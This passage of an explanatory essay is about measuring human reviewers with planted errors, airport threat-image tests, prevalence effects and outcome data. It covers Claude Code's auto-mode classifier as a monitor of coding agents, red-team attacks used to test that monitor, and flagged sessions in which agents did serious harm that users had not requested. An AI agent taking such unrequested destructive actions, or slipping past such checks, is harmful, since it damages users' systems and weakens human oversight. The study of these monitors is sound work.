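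The review log should record a planted error like any other proposal, with a marker that reviewers can't see. Without the marker, the tests would distort the ordinary signals. For example, if the invented team rejected 30 of 100 planted errors, its disagreement rate would rise from 3% to about 3.3%. Afterwards, the reviewer should learn that the proposal was a test, what the fault was and which document revealed it.

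### How many tests are enough

The intervals here come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a detection rate p in n tests, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Planted errors | Stopped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

The first row shows what a manager would typically have for one reviewer. If ten reviewers share the work and the tester plants 100 errors a month, each reviewer gets about ten. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 30% has a 15% chance of stopping at most one of the ten, and the same chance of stopping five or more. Reliably distinguishing a reviewer who detects 30% of errors from one who detects 50% takes about 90 tests of each.

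The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the tester makes 100 planted errors by copying ten originals ten times each, a reviewer who misses one copy will probably miss the next. The effective number of tests is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between results on copies of the same original. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 100 tests to about 53, and widens the interval to between 19% and 43%.

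### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran a planted-error test with 1,053 professional testers before it changed the default in Claude Code. It hired them through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

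The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
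|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his weblog that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The table suggests that people like these testers wouldn't catch many of those. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks together would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

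Testers also did worse in long sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Some of the drop could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue or habit.

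Working developers may not detect errors at the same 13.6% rate. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer guarding a real production database would probably check more carefully. But people who know they are being watched may also be more careful than usual. The study used only one kind of error, a command recognizably dangerous from its text alone. This suited auto mode, which Anthropic built to block destructive and irreversible actions. A planted command that was harmless in general but wrong for the task, like deleting branches on the shared server when the user meant the local ones, might have produced a smaller gap between auto mode and the testers.

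Anthropic gave no false rejection rate for either side, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. For the people, a rough substitute is the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8, compared with 1.4 for the invented team. After 50 prompts it was about 0.2, which is close to rejecting at random.

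Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, and it chose the test, the commands and what to publish. None of this seems likely to reverse the result, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. But the 13.6% rate shouldn't be assumed to hold for another company's reviewers. That company can measure its own rate with a hundred tests.

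### False threats in airport scanners

Airports have used planted errors for much longer. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners know that such tests occur but not when, and they press a button if they suspect a threat. The system immediately shows whether it had added one, and if so, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture.

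Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. That is about 1,650 tests per person, whereas Anthropic gave each person one. Anthropic's design gives a precise figure for the group but doesn't measure individual performance, which the airport wanted to measure.

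Buser and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguished screeners by splitting each person's tests into two halves and checking whether those who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gives a reliability between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups, took about 100 tests per screener. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Reaching those levels took 214 and 481 tests per screener, averaged over the study's eight half-years.

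A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport's data well and shows what happens with fewer tests. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, then ten tests (k = 0.1) give 0.07 / 0.37, or 0.19. About four-fifths of the variation in scores between reviewers with ten tests each would be luck. The figure depends on how much the reviewers differ in skill, so it would differ in another workplace, but it is a good reason not to discipline anyone over ten tests.

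The airport also checked whether planted threats measured the right thing by sending people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 of these covert tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score on the projected images was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of success. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so the projection scores were good for ranking screeners but overestimated how many real items they would catch.

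Some projected threats look wrong, for instance when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners 600 images from an airport, with and without the threat. About one image in six had this kind of misalignment, which raised the detection rate for those images by about 6.5 percentage points. Across all images, that inflates the detection rate by only about 1 point.

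Easy bags distorted the detection rate much more. The rate fell by about 10 points when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple, nearly empty bags. The software puts many of its threats into easy bags, but a smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered one. Planting errors in short, tidy proposals would distort a test of reviewers in the same way, because real errors tend to be in long ones.

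Projection data also show that performance falls with time on the task. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes, then got worse at an increasing rate. The initial drop was 2%, far smaller than the one Anthropic found, but screeners at many airports, unlike Claude Code's users, change position about every 20 minutes.

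### Rare errors

Planting errors also changes what reviewers expect to see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same effect in newly qualified professional baggage screeners.

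Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one and answered "absent" much more readily, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. The largest shifts came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average, though the direction of the shift was very consistent.

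This makes it hard to get a precise score quickly. To give each of ten reviewers 100 tests in a month, the tester would have to plant 1,000 errors among the invented team's proposals, raising the share of bad ones from 2% to about 11%. Suppose the reviewers respond by lowering their threshold for rejection by half a standard deviation, with d′ unchanged at 1.445. They would then reject 49% of bad proposals and 7% of good ones, so the tester would report a detection rate well above the 30% the team achieves in an ordinary month.

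The 49% would be accurate while the planting continued, because reviewers who can't tell planted errors from real ones would catch more of both. Airports use projected threats partly to raise detection in this way. But the figure may not hold for months or queues without tests, or for kinds of error that the tester never plants.

That last limit has experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the real displays contained one. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 real displays helped students find more of the real Ts. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it. Eye tracking suggested that students' attention went to shapes resembling the letter they had seen most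 often in the tests. A team that regularly gets planted duplicate invoices may therefore get better at spotting duplicates but not at noticing a wrong bank account.

One check is whether the false rejection rate on ordinary proposals rises when planting starts, as it does in the example above, but this may not always work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms, but in Becker and colleagues' first experiment false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

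All of this comes from people searching pictures, so applying it to payments or shell commands is an extrapolation. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite effect in some sorting tasks without feedback, where people put more borderline cases into a category as it becomes rarer. Reviewers who never hear whether they were right might therefore start rejecting proposals over trivial problems when serious errors are rare. Feedback after every item made the usual prevalence effect stronger, probably because most of the messages confirmed that there was nothing to find. It seems sensible to tell reviewers about the planted errors but not to congratulate them on each correct approval.

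The simplest way to limit the distortion is to plant few errors and collect results over several months. If the tester plants 20 a month, the invented team's share of bad proposals rises only from 2% to 2.2%, and the tester has 100 results after five months. Anthropic's approach of testing each person once avoids the distortion entirely but needs a great many people.

Planting more errors to keep reviewers alert is a separate decision, and a second reviewer may be a better use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

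### Doctors with deliberately bad advice

Medical researchers plant errors in the AI's advice instead of in a review queue. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that gave doctors invented cases and let them consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial included 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI. One group saw advice with serious errors inserted, while the other saw sound advice and served as a control, which a review queue lacks. The group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though using the advice was optional and only about 70% of the doctors did.

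*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then used planted errors to test a remedy. The study randomised 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. Each doctor worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

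Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The score measures the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not the share of planted errors they stopped. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which is sensible for a trial with six cases per doctor. In a clinic where the AI is wrong one time in fifty, though, a doctor might soon stop looking at the traffic light. And if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

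However, reviewers may not stay vigilant even when errors are frequent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led the readers to trust the system too much.

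### What testing costs

Planted errors take far longer to write than to review. If reviewers spend three minutes on each, 100 planted errors add 5 hours a month to the 500 hours that the hypothetical team needs to read its real proposals. If each convincing error takes half an hour to write, 100 of them would take 50 hours, so testers will be tempted to reuse them.

Reusing tests makes them easier to recognise. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores on projected threats rose over four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or may have learned to recognise the images, and the data couldn't show which. The rise also made the scores less useful for comparing screeners, because scores differ little when nearly everyone does well. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 tests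 per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

A tester can check whether reviewers recognize planted errors by letting them mark any proposal they believe is a test. Spotting any error can make reviewers suspect a test, so a fair comparison uses only proposals they rejected, some with planted errors and others that were real and bad. If reviewers mark 60% of the planted ones and 10% of the real ones, something about the planted ones is revealing that they are tests.

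Training raises a similar difficulty, since reviewers who study the errors they missed will do better on those errors even if they have learned nothing general. To account for this, a tester can hold back a set of planted errors and use it only after the training. Anthropic took this approach when it improved auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of attacks that had worked and held back a second set of attacks. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

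Reviewers who know about the tests may also treat real problems as tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who presses the button and learns that no threat was projected may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a suspicious payment. Waiting until the end of the day to reveal the tests would avoid this, but reviewers would then spend some of the day chasing faults that don't exist.

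People who discover that their employer has been secretly giving them false invoices may reasonably feel tricked and resentful, and may begin to reject good proposals to be safe. The airport's screeners and Anthropic's testers all knew that somebody was assessing them, and this didn't make the tests useless. An employer can announce that planted errors will appear, explain what will happen to the results, and keep only the timing and content secret. Staff can then object or negotiate before the tests begin.

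Most reviewers care more about how the test results are used than about the tests themselves. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. In the last six months of Buser and colleagues' study, no screener had seen enough projected threats for their score to reach a reliability of 0.9. Few organisations will test their reviewers nearly as often as airports do, so it seems fairer for them to use the results only for the team as a whole, to judge whether its workload is reasonable and to calibrate the other signals. This also gives reviewers less reason to warn each other when a test is under way.

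## Whether quick approvals turn out worse

Planted errors measure what reviewers miss in a test, but an organisation has to look at the outcomes of real proposals to learn whether quick approvals do more harm than slow ones. Simply comparing the outcomes of quick and slow approvals can give the wrong answer.

Suppose that in a later month the invented team has the same totals as before, but reviews 7,500 proposals quickly and 2,500 slowly, and that the organisation eventually finds all 140 bad proposals the team approved. Of these, 90 were approved in quick reviews and 50 in slow ones. That is 1.2% of the quick reviews and 2.0% of the slow ones, so quick reviews don't appear to turn out worse.

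Reviewers tend to hurry through routine proposals and slow down for difficult ones, which are more often bad. As a result, quick approvals turn out better than slow ones overall, but worse when the proposals compared are similarly difficult.

| | Quick reviews | Bad proposals approved | Slow reviews | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,000 | 63 (0.9%) | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Hard | 500 | 27 (5.4%) | 1,500 | 45 (3.0%) |
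| All | 7,500 | 90 (1.2%) | 2,500 | 50 (2.0%) |

Quick reviews do worse than slow ones on both easy and hard proposals. Slow reviews look worse overall only because 60% of them cover hard proposals, compared with 7% of quick reviews. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A fairer comparison gives both speeds the same mix of cases. The team's proposals are 80% easy and 20% hard, so the analyst weights the rates accordingly:

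quick: 0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 5.4% = 1.8%

slow: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3.0% = 1.0%

The split also helps decide where extra review time would do the most good. If the difference is due to speed, reviewing the 500 quick hard proposals slowly would stop 12 more bad ones. This would take 25 hours at three extra minutes each, or about two hours per bad proposal stopped. Doing the same for the 7,000 easy ones would stop 28 more but take 350 hours, or 12.5 hours per bad proposal stopped.

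In these figures, slow reviewers miss 50 bad proposals. In the earlier estimate from the evidence log, reviewers who opened everything missed only about 4 a month. That estimate assumed that bad proposals were equally common in both groups, but here they are more common among the slow reviews.

The analyst has to judge a proposal's difficulty from facts that existed before the review, such as the amount at stake, the number of documents or whether the supplier is new. Review time can't serve as a measure of difficulty, because the aim is to compare quick and slow approvals of equally difficult proposals.

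Even a good split into easy and hard proposals leaves some bias. Within the hard group, reviewers probably slow down most for the hardest proposals, so the gap between 5.4% and 3.0% may understate the effect of speed. Reviewers may also slow down because something looks wrong and then approve anyway. But people who approve quickly may be less skilled or less interested in the work, and might miss just as many errors if they took longer.

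If quick and slow reviews did equally well after the adjustment, a glance might be enough, or the slow reviewers might be reading everything and understanding very little of it. Planted errors would help distinguish these cases, because in the second one both groups would catch few of them.

### Easy cases at Meta

Meta's RADAR system approves some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes RADAR reviewed were reverted (undone) at a third of the rate of other changes, and caused production incidents (failures in the live service) at a fiftieth of the rate.

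However, RADAR only approves changes that look safe. It excludes several kinds of sensitive code, has a language model look for signs of risk, and for most changes requires a low score from another model that predicts incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the predictive model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if the same people had reviewed both groups equally well.

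The comparison also uses all 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, although RADAR itself landed only 331,720 of them in the codebase. If the others never went live, they could not have caused an incident, and the rates for the changes that did go live would be about 1.6 times as high. Those rates would still be well below the rates for other changes.

Adams and colleagues say that this isn't a causal estimate. When Meta relaxed RADAR's threshold from the safest 25% of changes by predicted risk to the safest 50%, many changes between those two thresholds must have moved from human review to automatic approval. Comparing incidents in that band before and after the threshold was relaxed would come much closer to measuring what the human reviewers had contributed, but the paper gives only the overall rates.

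### Outcomes that nobody sees

Rejected proposals have no outcome to measure. If the invented team refuses to pay a supplier, nobody learns whether the payment would have been fine. This is called the selective labels problem, because reviewers' decisions determine which cases later get a label of "good" or "bad". The bail researchers had the same problem with defendants whom judges had detained.

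Judging approvals by their outcomes rewards strictness. In an ordinary month, 140 of the team's 9,700 approvals are bad, or 1.4%. Suppose the team becomes tougher without becoming more skilled, as in the earlier example, and rejects 2,840 proposals, including 160 bad ones. It now approves 7,160, of which 40 are bad, or 0.6%. Its approvals look less than half as risky as before, but it also rejects about 2,440 more good proposals each month, which no outcome signal records.

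The problem affects the comparison of speeds because quick and slow reviews rarely have the same rejection rate. The rates in the table are shares of all reviews, including rejections. If all 300 rejections were slow and the analyst divided by approvals instead, the slow rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.3%, and slow reviewers would look worse because they had rejected some proposals.

Harm can also take a long time to appear. Suppose that 40% of bad approvals come to light within a month and 80% within six months. When the team reviewed slowly, 1.0% of its approvals were bad. It has recently sped up, and now 1.8% are bad. An analyst who compares six-month-old slow reviews with one-month-old quick ones will see rates of 0.80% and 0.72%, and may conclude that the change did no harm. Analysts can avoid this error by following every approval for the same length of time and leaving out those that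 are too recent.

People also find more harm where they look for it. A reviewer who has read a proposed payment carefully may check on it a week later, notice a mistake and reverse the payment. A colleague who approves payments out of habit may never discover the mistakes in them, so reversals could be more common after careful reviews than after careless ones.

### Insurance denials reversed on appeal

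Appeals are an especially selective signal because someone has to contest the decision. Many American health plans require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must agree to a treatment before the patient receives it. Approving a proposed denial means refusing to pay, as in the Cigna case.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that serve more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

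Only 11.5% of denials were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals make up about 9% of all denials. The overall error rate depends on the denials that nobody appealed. It was about 9% if all of those were correct, and about 81% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. It could be higher still if the patients with the strongest cases were too ill to appeal.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions a second time can narrow this range. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), sampled 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. Coding experts examined every file, and doctors read the medical records in some cases. They found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In the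 same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. The appealed denials were therefore a very poor guide to denials in general, but 13% still means that a great many people wrongly had to wait for care or go without it.

Recent figures for care after a hospital stay show that the overturn rate can be misleading on its own. They come from reports by the HHS inspector general, including *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, and from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

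| Type of care denied | Denials that patients appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The success rates range from 36% to 95%, but successful appeals differ much less as a share of all denials. The high success rate for skilled nursing therefore doesn't show that those denials were by far the worst. They could still be the worst, because nobody tested the 82% that patients didn't appeal.

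A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. The doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal, or the insurer may have had its own reasons to reverse the denial. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might also find it cheaper to grant them than to defend its denials.

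This may help explain why overturn rates differ between types of insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no automatic outside review. The 67% doesn't show that Medicare Advantage improved on the 80.7% of 2024, because it covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers and weights them by enrolment.

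An organisation that compares quick and slow decisions by how often they are reversed on appeal could be misled. If quick denials mostly concern small bills, few patients will appeal them, so few will be reversed, and the quick decisions will look sound even if many were wrong.

### How many outcomes are enough

Bad approvals are rare, so telling two rates apart takes a great many cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

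n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Telling 0.9% from 0.5%, as for the team's easy proposals, takes about 6,800 cases in each group. For the hard proposals, at 5.4% and 3.0%, about 1,100 are enough. The team would need roughly four months of data for the easy proposals, because it reviews only 1,000 of them slowly each month, and a month and a half for the hard ones.

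When the two kinds are combined, the adjusted difference after one month is 0.8 percentage points (1.8% versus 1.0%), with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.4 points. The team could therefore be fairly confident that quick reviews did worse, but not of how much worse.

This assumes that the organisation learns every outcome. If only one bad approval in five is discovered, the observed rates for easy proposals fall to 0.18% and 0.10%, and the comparison needs about 34,000 cases in each group. Few teams will have that many, so a finding of "no significant difference" in reversals or incidents is usually very weak evidence that quick approvals turn out no worse.

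Starting from the known failures can take less work. The analyst takes every approval that went badly, matches each with several good approvals of the same kind and difficulty, and compares how long the reviews took. Epidemiologists use this case-control design to study rare diseases. Among the invented team's hard proposals, 27 of the 72 bad approvals were quick (38%), compared with 473 of the other 1,928 reviews (25%). The analyst could estimate the 25% from a few hundred of those reviews instead of examining them all.

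### Reviewing a sample again

Reviewing a random sample of approvals a second time, as the inspector general did with denials, avoids having to wait for harm to appear or rely on people to complain. The sample can also include rejections, which would otherwise lack labels.

The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided or how long they took. The organisation should mix some rejections into the sample, because a reviewer who knows it contains only approvals will expect to agree. It should also remove any information that emerged after the first decision, so that the second reviewer doesn't judge the first in hindsight.

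When bad approvals are rare, even a low error rate in the second review can distort the comparison between quick and slow reviews. Suppose the second reviewer catches every bad approval but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. For easy proposals, a true error rate of 0.9% for quick reviews would be measured as about 1.9%, and a true rate of 0.5% for slow reviews as about 1.5%. Quick reviews would then appear only about a quarter worse, although their true error rate is nearly twice as high, and showing that the difference is real would take nearly 17,000 cases in each group. Having another expert check every approval flagged as bad fixes most of this and takes little extra work, since few are flagged.

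The sample should also include a much higher share of hard proposals than a random sample would. If each second review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,100 hard proposals from each group takes about 370 hours, while reviewing 6,800 easy ones from each takes more than 2,200. The analyst can then weight the results to match the normal mix of hard and easy proposals.

Second reviews give better labels, but they don't show that speed caused the errors. Testing that requires something other than the reviewer's choice to determine how long the review takes.

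### Giving people less time

If software assigns proposals to reviewers at random, fast and slow reviewers get the same mix of cases, even in ways that nobody has measured. The analyst can then compare all the proposals sent to fast reviewers with all those sent to slow ones. Random assignment removes the difference in difficulty, but fast reviewers may also differ in skill or experience, so a better method is to vary how much time the same reviewers have.

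The US Patent Office has unintentionally run an experiment on review time for decades. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours they get per application by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner's time per application falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications, most of them decided between 2002 and 2012.

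Supervisors generally assign applications at random within small groups of examiners who cover the same technology, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received easier cases. Frakes and Wasserman also compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, which removes any lasting difference in leniency between examiners. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of applications they granted went up by about 19 percentage points, or by 10 after adjusting for years of experience.

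Examiners who run short of time have a reason to grant, because the law treats an application as valid unless the examiner can explain why it isn't. A refusal therefore takes work, while a grant takes almost none, much as with a permission prompt. The examiners' other behaviour fits this explanation. After promotion, they relied less on the objection that an invention was obvious, which takes the most work to establish, and they contributed a smaller share of the earlier patents and publications cited in the patents they granted.

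Frakes and Wasserman tested whether promoted examiners granted more patents because they had become better at recognising good inventions. They looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7. Average quality fell as the number of grants rose, so the extra patents must have been worse than average.

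This reasoning also handles the selective labels problem. Researchers don't need to know what would have happened to the rejected applications, because they can infer the quality of the additional grants from the drop in the average.

Promotion changes other things besides time. At the two highest steps, examiners also gain authority to sign decisions themselves, so they might have become careless because fewer people were checking. But the grant rate also rose after the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. It then tended to fall while an examiner stayed at the same grade, before jumping again at the next promotion. Weaker supervision could explain this pattern only if supervisors relaxed after each promotion and then slowly tightened up again, which seems unlikely.

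The patent study is the best evidence here that less time causes worse approvals. But it concerns cuts of hours in the time allowed for each case, and an examiner given 23 hours still reads the application. It doesn't compare five-second approvals with four-minute ones.

A small experiment changed radiologists' reading speed directly. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and 12 of similar complexity at twice that pace. They made major misses in 6 of the 60 scans they read at normal speed (10%) and 16 of the 60 they read fast (27%). Four of the five did worse at the higher speed. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few people. The experiment also required radiologists to double their speed on every scan, whereas in an ordinary busy week they might save time on the easy ones.

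Observational evidence from radiology looks more reassuring. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. The two results could both be right, because radiologists who set their own pace can slow down for difficult scans. This protects patients but also hides the effect of speed in comparisons of fast and slow readings.

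An organisation can run its own version by changing its reviewers' quotas. The invented team's manager could set a normal quota in some weeks and a lower one in others, choosing the weeks at random, then have experts review a sample from each. Lowering the quota seems safer than raising it when the proposals can do serious damage. The result would also be useful to managers, who can change how much time reviewers have much more easily than how carefully they use it.

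### Code review and later defects

Research on software has mostly had to rely on observation. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes one study in which files later found to have defects had received faster reviews from fewer people. Reviewers normally slow down for complicated code, so difficulty alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern. This makes the finding somewhat stronger evidence than a plain correlation, though a tight deadline could still cause both hasty reviews and bad code. The same paper cites a study in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones.

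Other work suggests that much of the association comes from the code itself. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) modelled defects in releases of the Chrome browser and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. In one Qt release, a directory's estimated probability of defects rose by 42.3% if it had two or more changes that reviewers had passed without discussion. But this was the only one of 11 review measures directly linked to defects in that release, and the paper concludes that review affects defects only indirectly. Earlier defects in the same code predicted new ones more consistently.

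AI-written code has made the question more pressing because it has greatly increased the number of changes awaiting review. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment also doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. If hurried approval did obvious damage, it should have been visible at this company.

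For the most part, quality didn't drop. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

But the revert figure counts the changes that undid earlier work, not the changes they undid, so it can't show whether the faulty changes had received quick approvals, slow ones or no human review at all. Two weeks is also a short time to notice a subtle fault. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that the AI had introduced.

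Many faults never lead to a revert. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automatic code checker on the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents, to find the problems each fix had introduced. Most of these problems were "code smells", signs of poor design that make code harder to maintain, and many of the smells were rated highly severe. Outright bugs were rarer but often severe. Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge doesn't reliably indicate good code. An automatic checker misses some faults and exaggerates others, but it is easy enough to run on every approval, so an organisation could use it to compare quick and slow reviews of similar changes.

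### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a comparison of outcomes under human and automatic review, based on Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

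In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is useful evidence about the two kinds of review because it comes from real work, unlike the experiment with planted commands. It is weak evidence about speed because it doesn't include approval times. The people who let harmful actions through may have approved them in half a second, or they may have studied the command and misunderstood it.

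When a harmful command runs in a manual-approval session, the user may not have approved it. Many users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, but they still apply under manual approval. The command could have run under one of them without anyone seeing it, in which case the problem would be that the user wasn't asked, rather than that they judged poorly.

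The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. There would then be 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 seriously harmful auto mode sessions, so serious harm would be more common in auto mode despite its lower percentage. This would happen whenever auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. That is plausible because auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do something suspicious. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

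Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command manually, and Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes to production systems. Manual sessions would then contain more chances for serious harm, just as the invented team's slow reviews contained more hard proposals.

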